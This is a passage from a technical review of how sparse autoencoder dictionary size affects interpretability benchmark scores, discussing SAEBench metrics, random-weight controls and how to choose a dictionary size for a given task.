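The narrowness of some latents explains part of this. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, one detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. If they had tested it only in English, it would have seemed an excellent latent for living rooms. Running the translated test at several dictionary sizes could show whether larger dictionaries have more of these language-specific latents.

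Karvonen and colleagues report that all their SAEs beat probing on raw activations, but they compared $k$ latents with $k$ single numbers from the activation, whereas an ordinary classifier uses all the numbers at once. A single latent detects a concept much better than a single number from the activation does, but usually worse than a classifier trained for that concept. A researcher who has labels and only wants to detect one concept may not need a dictionary of any size.

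### Why narrow latents are easy to describe

Automated interpretability is one of the few scores that rise steadily with size, but the test may favour larger dictionaries. In SAEBench, the language model GPT-4o-mini writes a description of a latent based on texts that activate it. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts, each 128 tokens long, activate the latent. Two of these texts activate it most strongly, two are sampled with weighting by activation strength, and ten are random. The score is the accuracy of the predictions.

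A latent that fires only on "short" is easy to describe, and the model can find the right texts by looking for that word. "Words starting with S" is also easy to state, but almost any text contains such a word. The latent may fire on only some of these texts, and the description doesn't indicate which ones.

A larger dictionary can give the model an easier task even if none of its latents has a clearer meaning, because at the same L0 its average latent fires less often. With an L0 of 80, the average latent fires on one token in 205 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and on one in 819 in a dictionary of 65,536. If these tokens were spread independently, the latent would fire somewhere in about 47 per cent of random texts with the smaller dictionary and 14 per cent with the larger. Comparing latents with the same firing rate at both sizes would remove this advantage.

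SAEBench's sampling adds to the effect because it picks 1,000 live latents at random, without weighting them by how often they fire. In a large dictionary, most of the sampled latents will fire rarely, and the few broad latents that account for much of the activity will hardly affect the average.

The test also misses nearly all absorption. If the latent for words starting with S fails to activate on "short", this could lower the score only when "short" occurs in one of the ten random texts.

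A high score is also less impressive than it looks. If none of the random texts activates the latent, a model that always answers "no" is right on 10 of 14 texts, or 71 per cent. Most dictionaries score between 80 and 90 per cent. Shi and colleagues also point out that the network may not use a feature even if words describe it well.

### Random dictionaries and random networks

To find out how much of a score depends on what an SAE has learned, Chanin damaged a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 latents in two ways. In one version, he shuffled the decoder directions, so that each latent still fired on the same tokens but added the wrong vector. In the other, he replaced all the weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 at about 125. The scores on a shortened version of the benchmark were:

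| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probing, 5-dataset version | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113-dataset version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretability don't depend on the decoder, so they can't show whether a dictionary has learned the right directions. Their scores are also high for random weights. A dictionary with random weights gets almost 0.75 on probing, so a result of 0.75 is little evidence that a dictionary has learned anything. The interpretability score for random weights is close to the 71 per cent for always answering "no".

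Korznikov and colleagues went further and trained SAEs with one part held at or near random values. One version kept the decoder fixed at random directions, and another did the same with the encoder. A third let each decoder direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Their headline comparison on real activations was:

| Test | Constrained | Fully trained |
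| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They conclude that the current tests can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The results support this, but they don't show that a trained SAE's latents are no better than random. A latent that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, whereas even the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's activation space would reach only about 0.1. The encoder is also free to learn when that feature is present, and two of the four tests measure only the encoder. This explains why these SAEs did so much better than Chanin's random weights.

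The experiment also shows why an SAE can score well even if its latents are not stable across seeds. Suppose two such SAEs start from different random directions, and one latent in each moves as far as it can towards the same feature. Each latent then has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, but the two latents have a similarity of only 0.36 with each other. A comparison of seeds with the usual threshold of 0.7 would treat them as unrelated.

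Another control replaces the language model instead of the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. On TPP, the SAEs for the random network scored higher, though the researchers caution against comparing this score between models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes a stronger claim about interpretability in its title. That study used a different scoring method, which may explain why Karvonen and colleagues still found a small difference.

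An SAE trained on a network with random weights can still learn latents that are easy to describe, because the network turns different words into different vectors. The SAE can learn a latent for a single word even though the network has learned nothing about that word. A larger dictionary has room for more of these single-word latents, which could raise its interpretability score.

A score supports a particular size only if it compares well with several others. It should exceed the scores of a random SAE with the same size and L0 and of an SAE trained on a randomized copy of the network. For detecting concepts, it should also come close to the score of an ordinary classifier on the raw activations, unless the SAE offers something the classifier lacks, such as finding concepts nobody has labelled. It should exceed the score of the next size by more than the variation between training runs.

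The random controls have to be repeated at each size, because a larger random dictionary has more latents and so a better chance that one will match a concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues used one size per model, and Chanin tested random weights only at 16,384 latents. Their results show how high a score must be to beat a random control at those sizes, but not whether the advantage of training grows or shrinks as the dictionary gets larger. Both studies also relied mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a model from 2024.

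### Choosing a size for a task

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes for each task. The better of the two Gemma Scope dictionaries depends on the task. The one with 16,384 latents is better for detecting a profession with a single latent, but the one with 65,536 is slightly better for changing a city's country while keeping its other attributes.

Researchers who followed this or similar advice have reached different conclusions. Smaller dictionaries worked better for changing the first letter that Gemma gave for a word, and larger ones worked better for matching the labelled hierarchies of Peng and colleagues. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the number of active latents mattered more than size. In the unlearning test, the layer mattered more than size. Dictionaries for the last layer tested scored near zero at every size from 16,000 to a million latents.

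Large dictionaries can also contain useful latents that nobody was looking for. In a dictionary of about a million latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found one that fires on ungrammatical sentences. Its predictions often differed from the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. On the mislabelled examples, this single latent was more accurate than an ordinary classifier, probably because a classifier with thousands of weights can fit the errors as well as the rule. However, the ordinary classifier also flagged many of the same errors, and the researchers don't report whether a smaller dictionary has a similar latent.

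Bussmann and colleagues say the recommended approach is to train SAEs of several sizes and test each one, but that this takes a lot of computation. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each of their SAEs on one graphics processor. At that rate, training three sizes at six levels of sparsity would take about nine days, and running all of SAEBench on the 18 SAEs would take at least another 33 hours. Researchers can skip the training if they study a model covered by an existing collection of SAEs, such as Gemma Scope.

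Trying many sizes also makes it easier to be misled by chance. If four sizes are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of $s$, the highest of the four scores will on average be about $1.0\,s$ too high. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing between classifiers on one part of the data and reporting the accuracy on another. The same procedure works for dictionary size if there are enough labelled examples for both parts.
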